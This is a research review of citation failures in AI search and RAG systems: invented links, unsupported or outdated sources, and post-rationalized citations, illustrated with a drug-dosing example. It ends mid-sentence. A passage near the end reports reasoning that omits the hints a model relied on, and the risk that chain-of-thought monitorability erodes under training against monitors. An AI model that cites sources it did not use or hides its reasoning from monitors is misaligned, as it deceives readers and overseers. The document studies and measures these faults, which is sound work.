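An invented source is the easiest fault to find, because a reader only has to look it up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web links that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). If a page failed to load, their software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and they counted the link as invented if the archive had never saved one.

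By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of links had probably never existed, depending on the system. In total, 5 to 18 percent failed to load, including links to pages that had since gone offline. The archive is incomplete, so some of the links counted as invented may once have worked.

The two deep research agents, which search over many rounds and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight models with ordinary search. One agent invented 13.3 percent and the other 3.5 percent, so searching in rounds doesn't by itself explain the agents' higher overall rate. Results also varied by subject in a second test with questions from 32 fields, where 4.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine.

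A retrieval system can avoid invented sources by letting the model cite only the identifiers of passages it received. Some systems instead let the model write references freely, so it may add some from memory. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 percent of GPT-4o's references and 38 percent of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers searched online for these extra references and could not find 13 percent of GPT-4o's and 77 percent of Llama's.

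Newer models don't always invent fewer legal citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of citations with no matching case, or with the wrong case name, was around 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models. It fell to 1.2 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1. These were drafting requests to general chatbots, so the rates don't apply to legal research tools that search a database.

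### Sources that do not support the statement

A real source can mislead more easily than a fabricated one, because the link works and the title looks right. In *Verified Misguidance*, one of the largest studies of this problem, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with web search, from five companies, on 11,200 questions from 28 online communities. The subjects ranged from medicine and law to programming. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and compared them with the sentences that cited them, which gave 761,495 pairs to judge.

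A language model scored each sentence from one to five for how faithfully it reflected its source. Of the sentence-source pairs, 30.6 percent scored one or two, which the study counts as a failure. In most failures, the page didn't contain the claim at all. Separately, 27.1 percent of citations went to a type of source that experts had rated unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

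Models that chose unsuitable sources less often tended to misrepresent their sources more often. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0 percent of its citations and misrepresented the source in 42.3 percent. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30.1 percent and 12.3 percent. No model did well on both measures, so a developer who checks only one could pick the wrong system.

Seo and colleagues could download only 58 percent of the distinct pages, and forums were especially likely to block downloads. The researchers therefore consider their failure rates lower bounds. The rates could also be too high, because the downloaded text may lack something the model saw, such as a table or text from an earlier version of the page.

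In medicine, a tool called SourceCheckup tests whether cited sources support the statements in chatbot answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the models had retrieval.

The same fault appears in court filings. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The tracker includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it shows that the problem is common in absolute terms but does not give an error rate.

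The best-known error rates for legal research tools are now mainly of historical interest. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of answers. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution with these figures in 2026 because the tested products appear to have been older versions.

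A newer test by the evaluation company Vals AI compared the legal research products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. All four AI products scored within four points of each other and above the lawyers, according to *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Accuracy made up half of the score, so a high total doesn't establish that each citation supported its statement. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and another large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). The results therefore leave out the products that Magesh and colleagues at Stanford had tested.

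Users still describe this fault in those products. In an interview for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The assistant might say that courts are split and cite a case that doesn't contain what the assistant attributed to it. One lawyer's experience can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a plausible but wrong summary of a genuine case is hard to catch without reading the case.

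### How do people and models judge support?

A person or model judges citation support by comparing a statement with the passage attached to it. The result depends on how finely the judge divides the answer. Suppose the drug X answer reads "Give 10 mg, since clearance is above 25 ml/min, and repeat the blood test in a week." The 2019 guideline supports the threshold but doesn't cover the blood test. A judge who scores whole sentences would fail the citation, while one who scores each claim separately would pass part of it. Citation support rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that divide answers differently.

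Models are good at detecting citations to an unrelated source but much worse at detecting citations to the wrong page of the right source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The alterations ranged from citing an unrelated case, the easiest version, to citing a different page of the same case, the hardest. The models received the legal passage and the cited text and had to decide whether the citation supported the proposition.

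The table shows results for four of the fourteen model configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

When models failed to notice that a citation pointed to the wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic. Explicitly telling them to check the cited page raised the share of these errors they caught in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more valid citations. A similar checker for drug X might accept any paragraph about the drug and the kidneys, even one that gives a different threshold.

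A checker with a search tool still faces a trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 check them by looking up the cited cases over several steps. It caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0 percent implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It caught only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the page numbering that lawyers cite.

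Human judges also disagree. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample of Verma's citations, and all three agreed on nine of ten from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. Their labels matched the expected ones 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. Some of the altered citations may still have been partly right, since two pages of the same opinion can support the same point.

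In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of medical experts judged the same samples of items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.76 on whether a passage supported a statement and 0.51 on whether a statement in an answer was true. The experts had the passage in front of them when judging support, but their judgments of truth may have depended more on what each of them already knew.

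Finding the evidence oneself is even harder. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others, and four in five of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly.

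The researchers then had AI models check the same reports and submit evidence wherever they disagreed with the existing verdict. The specialists decided which side had the better case, and after four rounds their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent. Stronger models joined in later rounds, so the improvement doesn't come from the specialists alone. Still, the result suggests that experts are better at weighing two arguments than at searching for every relevant fact themselves.

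### Sources that are false or out of date

If a source is wrong, an accurate check of citation support will still pass an answer that repeats the error. *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model (LLM) Outputs* (Harada, 2026) uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but contain incorrect or unsupported content. The paper's narrower marker applies when the cited source supports the answer but the answer is wrong, as with the 10 mg recommendation.

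Harada found this marker in 25.8 percent of 120 answers in the worst of four conditions. But the answers were scripted to contain such errors, and one person assigned all the labels. The study shows how a hospital could record the fault but does not estimate how often it occurs in real systems.

In law, whether a source still supports a claim can depend on a later decision by another court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that legal support also depends on the date, the jurisdiction, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. A judgment from 2015 may contain the quoted rule but have no force today because a higher court overruled it in 2020. Similarly, in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, a commentator suggested that outdated data or gaps in the jurisdictions covered might explain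 some of the tools' mistakes in Vals AI's test.

Open web search adds sources whose authorship is unclear. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16 percent of the distinct sources cited in the answers as AI-written. An AI-written page may be accurate, and a detector can make mistakes, so the figure is not the share of sources that are inaccurate. The risk is that one model writes a page that repeats an error and another model cites that page as independent evidence.

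Seo and colleagues found that the share of unsuitable sources nearly doubled for most models on high-stakes subjects such as health and money. The type of source gives readers a rough warning. They can often see that a citation leads to a blog, but an outdated guideline is harder to spot because it comes from the kind of institution a careful reader would trust.

None of these studies measures how often a supporting source has been superseded. To measure this, researchers would need each source's history as well as its text. A system can at least show the publication date beside every passage. The doctor would then see that the guideline on drug X was from 2019, but not that a revision existed.

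### How often does the search miss what the answer needs?

Coverage is the share of the facts needed for a correct answer that appear in the retrieved passages. Kim and colleagues measured it on 100 questions from real patients and 100 long case questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The reference answers were broken down into statements, 1,925 of which were necessary for a correct answer. GPT-4o broke down the answers to the examination questions.

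A search program specialised in biomedical text returned 16 passages for each question from research articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks, StatPearls and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then answered every question with and without the passages, which gave 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments:

| What the experts judged | Number of judgments |
|---|---|
| Whether each passage supported each necessary statement | 1,925 × 16 = 30,800 |
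| Which retrieved passages the models' references matched | 1,627 × 16 = 26,032 |
| Whether each statement in the answers was true | 15,970 |
| Whether each answer included each necessary statement | 1,925 × 4 = 7,700 |

In this study, coverage has a simple formula:

Coverage at k = necessary statements supported by at least one of the top k passages / all necessary statements

With all 16 passages, coverage was 33 percent. It was 40 percent for the patients' questions and 26 percent for the examination questions, whose long case histories may have made the search less accurate. Only 22 percent of the passages were relevant, even though a passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported just one necessary statement. For 31 percent of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant.

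The models also chose poorly from the passages the search had found. Each question had about 3.5 relevant passages on average. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them and 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant passages and 1.6 irrelevant ones.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse on average. The share of answers without any factual error fell from 68 to 62 percent for GPT-4o, or by 12 answers out of 200, and by one percentage point for Llama. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. The share of necessary statements that the answers included fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama.

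Retrieval had a benefit that these averages don't show. Among necessary statements supported by a passage that GPT-4o cited, retrieval raised the share that its answers included from 68.2 to 71.7 percent. Among necessary statements that no passage supported, retrieval lowered the share from 64.2 to 62.1 percent. Llama's share for unsupported statements fell from 51.3 to 44.8 percent.

When no retrieved passage supported a necessary statement, GPT-4o still included it in its answer 62 percent of the time. These statements presumably came from the model's training. They may well be right, but a reader can't check them against the displayed evidence.

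GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Llama-3.1-8B is small, so current models may not show the same drop in factuality. The coverage figure depends less on the answering model, because the search ran only once, on the original question, and a stronger model would have received the same 16 passages. It could raise coverage only by writing better queries or searching again, which this part of the study did not test.

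High coverage can also give readers false confidence. The correct dose of drug X depends on three facts: the standard dose is 10 mg, doctors halve it when clearance is low, and the current threshold for low clearance is 30 ml/min. The system found the first two, so its coverage was two thirds, twice the average in Kim and colleagues' study. But without the threshold, a reader can't tell whether to halve the dose.

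### Better results from a single guideline

Newer studies in which someone chose the right documents beforehand report much better results. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 50 questions about the German guideline for cancer of the mouth. Each model answered with and without passages from the 156-page guideline. The search found the right material among its top five passages 92 percent of the time.

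An automated judge found hallucinated content in 42 percent of the answers without retrieval and 4 percent of those with it. Accuracy rose with retrieval by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, mostly because the weaker models improved. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were already strong, the gain was not statistically significant.

The researchers relied on the automated judge because human experts could tell 98.5 percent of the time which answers had used retrieval, even after software had removed the citations, so the experts' expectations could have affected their ratings. The judge wasn't told which answers had used retrieval, but it may have responded to the same cues.

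*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* reports a similar result on 130 neurology questions. GPT-4o answered 60 percent correctly on its own and 87 percent with guideline documents. A different model with web search answered 67 percent correctly. Because the models differed, the study can't show how much of the gap between 87 and 67 percent came from the documents.

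Retrieval seems to work well when the collection is small and contains the answer, but whoever chose that collection has already done much of the work of finding the decisive source. The test of the cancer guideline also took its correct answers from the same guideline, in a version from March 2021, so an answer that faithfully repeated an outdated recommendation would have counted as correct. In a similar test based only on the 2019 guideline for drug X, 10 mg would count as correct.

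### More rounds can return the same documents

Searching again can find evidence that the first search missed, and on average it makes answers more complete. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, gave a model different search programs and had it search for one, two or three rounds before answering. The questions came from fields such as biology, economics and robotics, and experts had listed the aspects that a complete answer should cover. With the best search program, the average completeness score rose from 4.14 out of 5 after one round to 4.42 after three. With BM25, which matches words, it rose from 3.82 to 4.25.

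Individual runs could still get stuck. The researchers examined 175 runs in which the model decided when to stop. In one, it searched for twelve rounds and received five passages each time. The 60 results included only 28 different documents, because the search kept returning the same ones even though the model worded its queries very differently. The model never found evidence on the two most important aspects of the question.

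New documents don't guarantee progress either. In another run, the model wrote a new query in each of seven rounds, but all seven concerned the same half of a two-part question about climate data. In a third, it searched for thirteen rounds, found neither of the documents it needed, and then wrongly concluded that a piece of robotics software was obsolete. The study describes these runs as examples of recurring patterns but doesn't report how often each pattern occurs.

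A long log can therefore make a search look more thorough than it was, because twelve rounds may return only a few distinct documents. The harness could report how many new documents each round added. For drug X, a further search for "drug X dose clearance below 25" would probably return the 2019 guideline again, because the query repeats the guideline's threshold.

### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

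Kim and colleagues tested two remedies for the problems they had found. The first was a filter, trained on the experts' judgments, that removed irrelevant passages before the model received them. The second used the model's first answer as a new search query, since a draft answer often contains more useful terms than the original question.

Each remedy alone gave inconsistent results, but the two together helped on difficult questions. Compared with no retrieval, the combination raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12.0 percentage points on one set of medical examination questions and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same sets but did not improve on three easier sets, where it already answered most questions correctly.

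A draft answer can also steer the search in the wrong direction. If the draft says that patients above 25 ml/min need the full dose, the new query will favour passages that contain the old threshold. A filter trained to keep relevant text will keep these outdated passages. To find the revision, the system needs a query aimed at checking the draft, such as "drug X kidney dosing guideline update".

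### Checking support and looking for contrary evidence

Software can correct many faults in the sources an answer already cites. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of links that failed to load dropped below 1 percent for each model, including a fall from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A weaker model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

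*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes dividing a medical answer into single facts and checking each one against the source documents. This makes a partly supported sentence easier to correct.

A checker needs to search beyond the cited sources to find out that one is outdated. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built such a checker, DeepFact-Eval, for claims in research reports. It reads the whole report to understand the claim, writes several queries that approach the subject from different angles, and summarises the documents it finds. It then uses detailed questions to check each document, since a summary may leave out the decisive detail. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again, up to a limit.

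On the team's own benchmark, the checker was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than GPTResearcher, a general research agent that the team had adapted to check claims. The checker doesn't search specifically for contradictions, but it can find them because it searches broadly for evidence on either side. For drug X, a checker of this kind might find the 2025 revision if its search covered the publisher's website. If it used the same incomplete index as the original system, it would probably miss the revision again, and finding no contrary evidence wouldn't show whether any existed outside that index.

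### Declining to answer

When the evidence is insufficient, the system can abstain and pass the question to a person. Demir tested whether models abstain when the correct legal authority is missing. The questions came from CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions with the description of a cited case removed. The model has to pick the cited case's holding from a list. A holding is the legal rule the court took from the case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer.

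Six generative models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. One likely reason is that developers often train and test models with scoring that gives a point for a lucky guess and nothing for abstaining. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a holding on 30 percent of the questions that had no correct one, but it also abstained on 26 percent of the questions that did.

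On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, this error rate fell to 9.4 percent, but unnecessary human reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent of questions.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Demir scores each arrangement like this:

Cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

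Here k is the number of unnecessary reviews that would do as much harm as one wrong citation. With the percentages above, the total harm is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The pair is therefore the better choice once k exceeds about 1.1, when a wrong citation is only slightly worse than an unnecessary review. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half of all questions to a person. A law firm might accept that for an important brief, but a busy hospital could not do it for every question about a dose.

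The test made abstaining easier than it is in practice, because the list included "none of these". In the drug X run, the model had a clear threshold and a patient above it, so its evidence gave it no reason to abstain. A more useful output would have been the dose with a note that the newest guideline found was from 2019 and that the system had not searched for a revision.

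## Did the model use the passage it cites?

The drug X log shows that model B received the 2019 guideline before it answered 10 mg. But the log would look the same if the model had taken the dose from the drug label or from its training.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The system retrieved the document.
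- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

A reader can check the first condition in the log and judge the second by comparing the two texts. Testing the third requires an experiment. If a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems do it by design, writing the answer first and then looking for matching sources.

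The definition has two testable consequences. If researchers change the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or support it from another source, such as a different document or its memory. If they add irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained for retrieval-augmented generation:

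1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited part of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for those words.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the doctored passage for the copied words.

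The stray phrase "Emperor penguin" supports no claim, so a model that cites the source it relied on should ignore it. When the phrase was added to a passage from a random document, Command R+ cited that passage in 12 percent of cases. It did so in 57 percent of cases when it had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and in 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else.

These results are mainly of historical interest, partly because the model dates from 2024. The test also had no control for how often the model would cite the same passages without the planted words.

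### A repeat with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a control. They required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words from the model's own answer.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

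They calculated the effect of the planted words by subtraction:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term is always zero, because the researchers chose passages that the model didn't cite in the original context, and removing the planted words restores that context. The attributable rates were 14.0 percent on Natural Questions, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

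The control made the biggest difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had selected only passages that the answer already cited. The rate of 79 to 90 percent with planted words was therefore an artefact of that selection, not evidence of very frequent post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the attributable rate was 11 to 20 percent, although three of the four datasets had few usable questions.

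Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible. One agent, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The main reward compares the final answer with a reference answer, so citing the wrong passage does not lower that reward. All the agents received five fixed passages in this test, and they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

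### Changing the fact instead

In the Ledger example, the model may have answered from memory, or it may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. Researchers can find out where an answer came from by changing the fact itself, which tests the first consequence of the definition.

For drug X, an investigator could change the guideline's threshold from 25 to 35 ml/min and rerun the answering step. A model that applies the guideline would now recommend 5 mg, since 28 is below 35, while one that relies on its memory or on the drug label would repeat 10 mg.

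Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six open models on 800 general-knowledge questions in *Cited but Unused*. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When they dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still answered 1977 and cited three passages.

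Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers with a clear outcome repeated the original value, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of these answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as among answers that followed the passages. A reader therefore can't recognise an answer from memory by a missing citation.

The rates depend heavily on how far the false value is from the true one. The seven-billion-parameter model's rate was 4.6 percent when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may be showing good judgement, so the smaller changes probably give the better estimate. An earlier version of the test also left the true value in some passage titles, where the model could read it. Correcting this lowered the same model's rate from 18.7 to 8.2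 percent.

### Why "57 percent" and "one in seven" measure different things

Khan and Bhuyan report as their main result that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful. The studies counted different things, so the results do not show that post-rationalization has fallen from 57 percent to 14 percent.

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the passages | Add words from the answer to one passage | Add words from the answer to one passage | Replace a value in every passage |
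| Counted as unfaithful | The model cites the doctored passage | The citation for that claim moves to the doctored passage | The model repeats the original value |
| Share of what | New answers that repeat the copied words | All claims tested | Answers that give a clear result |
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Six models, 0.5 to 14 billion |
| Result | 57% for relevant but uncited passages | 2.9 to 14.8% for relevant but uncited passages | 1.2 to 15.7% |

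The citation rules also differed. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the doctored passage and keep the original citation, but the Qwen model could cite only one. Some of the relevant passages that Command R+ hadn't cited may already have supported the statement, which would make citing them reasonable.

The rate was about one in seven on only two of the four datasets. It was about one in eleven on QAMPARI and one in 34 on RAGTruth. These rates were measured on doctored passages, so they don't show how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results can be read another way, since a model that cites a passage containing the words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

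Later work sometimes drops these qualifications. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in up to 57 percent of citations in current systems, the model answers from memory and then selects a source. The planting test did not measure current systems in general or whether answers came from memory.

### Does the written reasoning show what happened?

Many logs also contain the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. For drug X, this might include a note that 28 is above the threshold of 25. An auditor might hope to learn from this reasoning whether the guideline affected the dose.

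*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the parts of such a log fit together for several search agents, including two of the agents Khan and Bhuyan tested. The table shows Search-R1's scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Link in the log | Question for the scorer | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to query | Does the reasoning justify the search? | 0.94 | 0.82 |
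| Results to reasoning | Does the reasoning make proper use of what the search found? | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning to answer | Does the answer appear in the reasoning before it? | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The weakest step is using the retrieved text in the reasoning. Better answers didn't guarantee a better score on this step. A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate on Natural Questions, but it scored only 0.24 for using the results. It often went straight to the next search without writing anything about the documents it had just retrieved.

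Xu, Wu and colleagues then developed VERITAS, a training method that also rewards reasoning that uses the retrieved text. Across seven datasets, the average score for using the text in this way rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 percent. The model that scored the use of the text had also supplied the reward during training, so the agent may partly have learned to produce reasoning which that model scores highly.

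All of these scores compare one text with another, which doesn't show whether the passage influenced the answer. A model could summarise the guideline accurately and still choose 10 mg because it learned that dose in training. To test for influence, researchers have to change something, such as the cited passage, and see whether the answer changes too.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) required open models doing legal reasoning to name the legal authority behind each decision. In one test, they replaced the name of the precedent in a court opinion with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text unchanged. The models changed their choice of legal rule in at most 21.7 percent of cases. The surrounding text may have been enough to identify the rule, so this result doesn't establish that the models ignored the precedent.

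A test with confidentiality agreements gives stronger evidence. The researchers asked the models about two obligations in the same contract and looked at the cases where the correct answers differed. The models changed their answer in only 50 to 67 percent of these cases, although they usually named the right obligation in their reasoning. Each model had only twelve such cases, and some of the failures were probably ordinary mistakes, since the models' overall accuracy was 58 to 77 percent.

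A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning a correction, so the written steps don't show how it got 13.

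*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found more encouraging results when it tested eleven models with hints that they had to decode before using. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. They had no instruction to hide anything, however, and the paper warns that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against a system that monitors their reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative when a model must work through several steps, such as calculating a patient's kidney clearance from age, weight and a blood test, than when it can recall a dose directly.

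### What happens if a passage is removed?

A deletion test removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score in roughly this form:

Score of passage i = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

A large positive score means the answer depended on the passage. A low score is harder to interpret. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may have little effect, because the model can still get the fact from the other.

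Another problem is that deleting a passage can hide its influence. If an investigator deletes the 2019 guideline in the Drug X example, the model still has the drug label, which gives 10 mg as the standard dose. It would probably answer 10 mg again, and the guideline would seem to have had no influence. Changing the guideline's threshold to 35 instead could reveal its influence, because the model might then answer 5 mg.

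Shapley values deal with overlapping passages by averaging each passage's effect over every possible combination of the others. Calculating them exactly takes 2ⁿ combinations for *n* passages, or 32 for five passages and 65,536 for sixteen. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore samples at most ten combinations per passage for larger sets, which is at most 160 for sixteen passages.

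Abbas and colleagues tested whether such methods could identify the answers that their substitution test had traced to memory. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Score | Model runs per claim |
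|---|---|---|
| Check whether any passage supports the claim | 0.53 | Separate checking model |
| Delete one passage at a time | 0.54 | One per passage, plus one |
| ContextCite, which deletes random combinations | 0.51 | 32 to 256 |
| Compare the model's certainty about the disputed number with and without passages | 0.78 | 2 |

The method that needed the least computation did best, but the researchers had given it the number to examine. In a matched comparison, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when it had to search the whole answer. It also mainly detects what the model can produce without the passages, rather than what the model used. For 220 of the claims, the model could produce the original value without any passages, but in 191 of those it still followed the edited passages.

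Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with that memory. This explains ordinary use well, where the passage and the model's memory often agree. It fits their experiment less well, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value. A careful checker should have noticed the mismatch, so the score of 0.53 seems to reflect weak checkers too.

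Deletion can also be part of a system's normal operation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts money-laundering alerts and checks how its explanations respond to changes in the evidence. With these checks, the system scored 0.76 for updating its explanations after losing a key piece of evidence, compared with 0.57 for retrieval alone.

### Looking inside the model

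Researchers can also study the calculations that produce a citation. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation.

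One question asked for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document contained the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Copying the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both. The values at the answer itself were not among the most influential. This suggests that the model cites a document partly because a name in the question matches a name in the document, whether or not it took the answer from there.

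The researchers could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. When they strengthened the relevant parts of the network by 20 percent, the model added more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers stayed about as accurate.

The study covered one model and mostly single-document questions. It didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so it can't establish that answering and citing are separate processes. Activation patching also needs access to the model's internal values, which companies generally don't give to customers. Even ContextCite needs the model's full output probabilities, and *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that leading models typically don't provide these. A hospital that uses a commercial model may only be able to change the passages and compare the answers.

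### When does this matter to the reader?

A doctor who has read the cited passage, and knows that it is current and covers the patient's case, has little reason to care how the model arrived at the dose. A pharmacist may also remember a dose before looking it up, and the reference supports the dose just as well.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't fully judge the source. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical questions as examples, because the documents are complex and a simple check that they support the answer may miss something. A reader in that position may take the citation as a sign that the model based its answer on the document.

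Whether the model used the passage also matters when the retrieved passages disagree. Suppose the search had found both the 2019 guideline and the 2025 revision, but the model took the old threshold from its training data and cited only the 2019 guideline. The doctor would open a real citation that supports 10 mg and see no sign of the conflict. If the model had worked from the passages, it would at least have had to choose between the two thresholds.

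Whether the model used the passage affects how the hospital can fix mistakes. If the model answers from memory, adding the 2025 revision to the index may not change the dose it gives. A support check should then catch the contradiction between the answer and the new citation, but the hospital would have to change the model or its instructions to correct the dose.

An answer can be faithful to its passages and still be false. The model that dated the iPhone to 1967 followed its passages, and even a perfectly faithful model would answer 10 mg from the 2019 guideline.

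Current detectors are too inaccurate to put a useful warning on individual answers. Abbas and colleagues calculate that flagging is worthwhile only if

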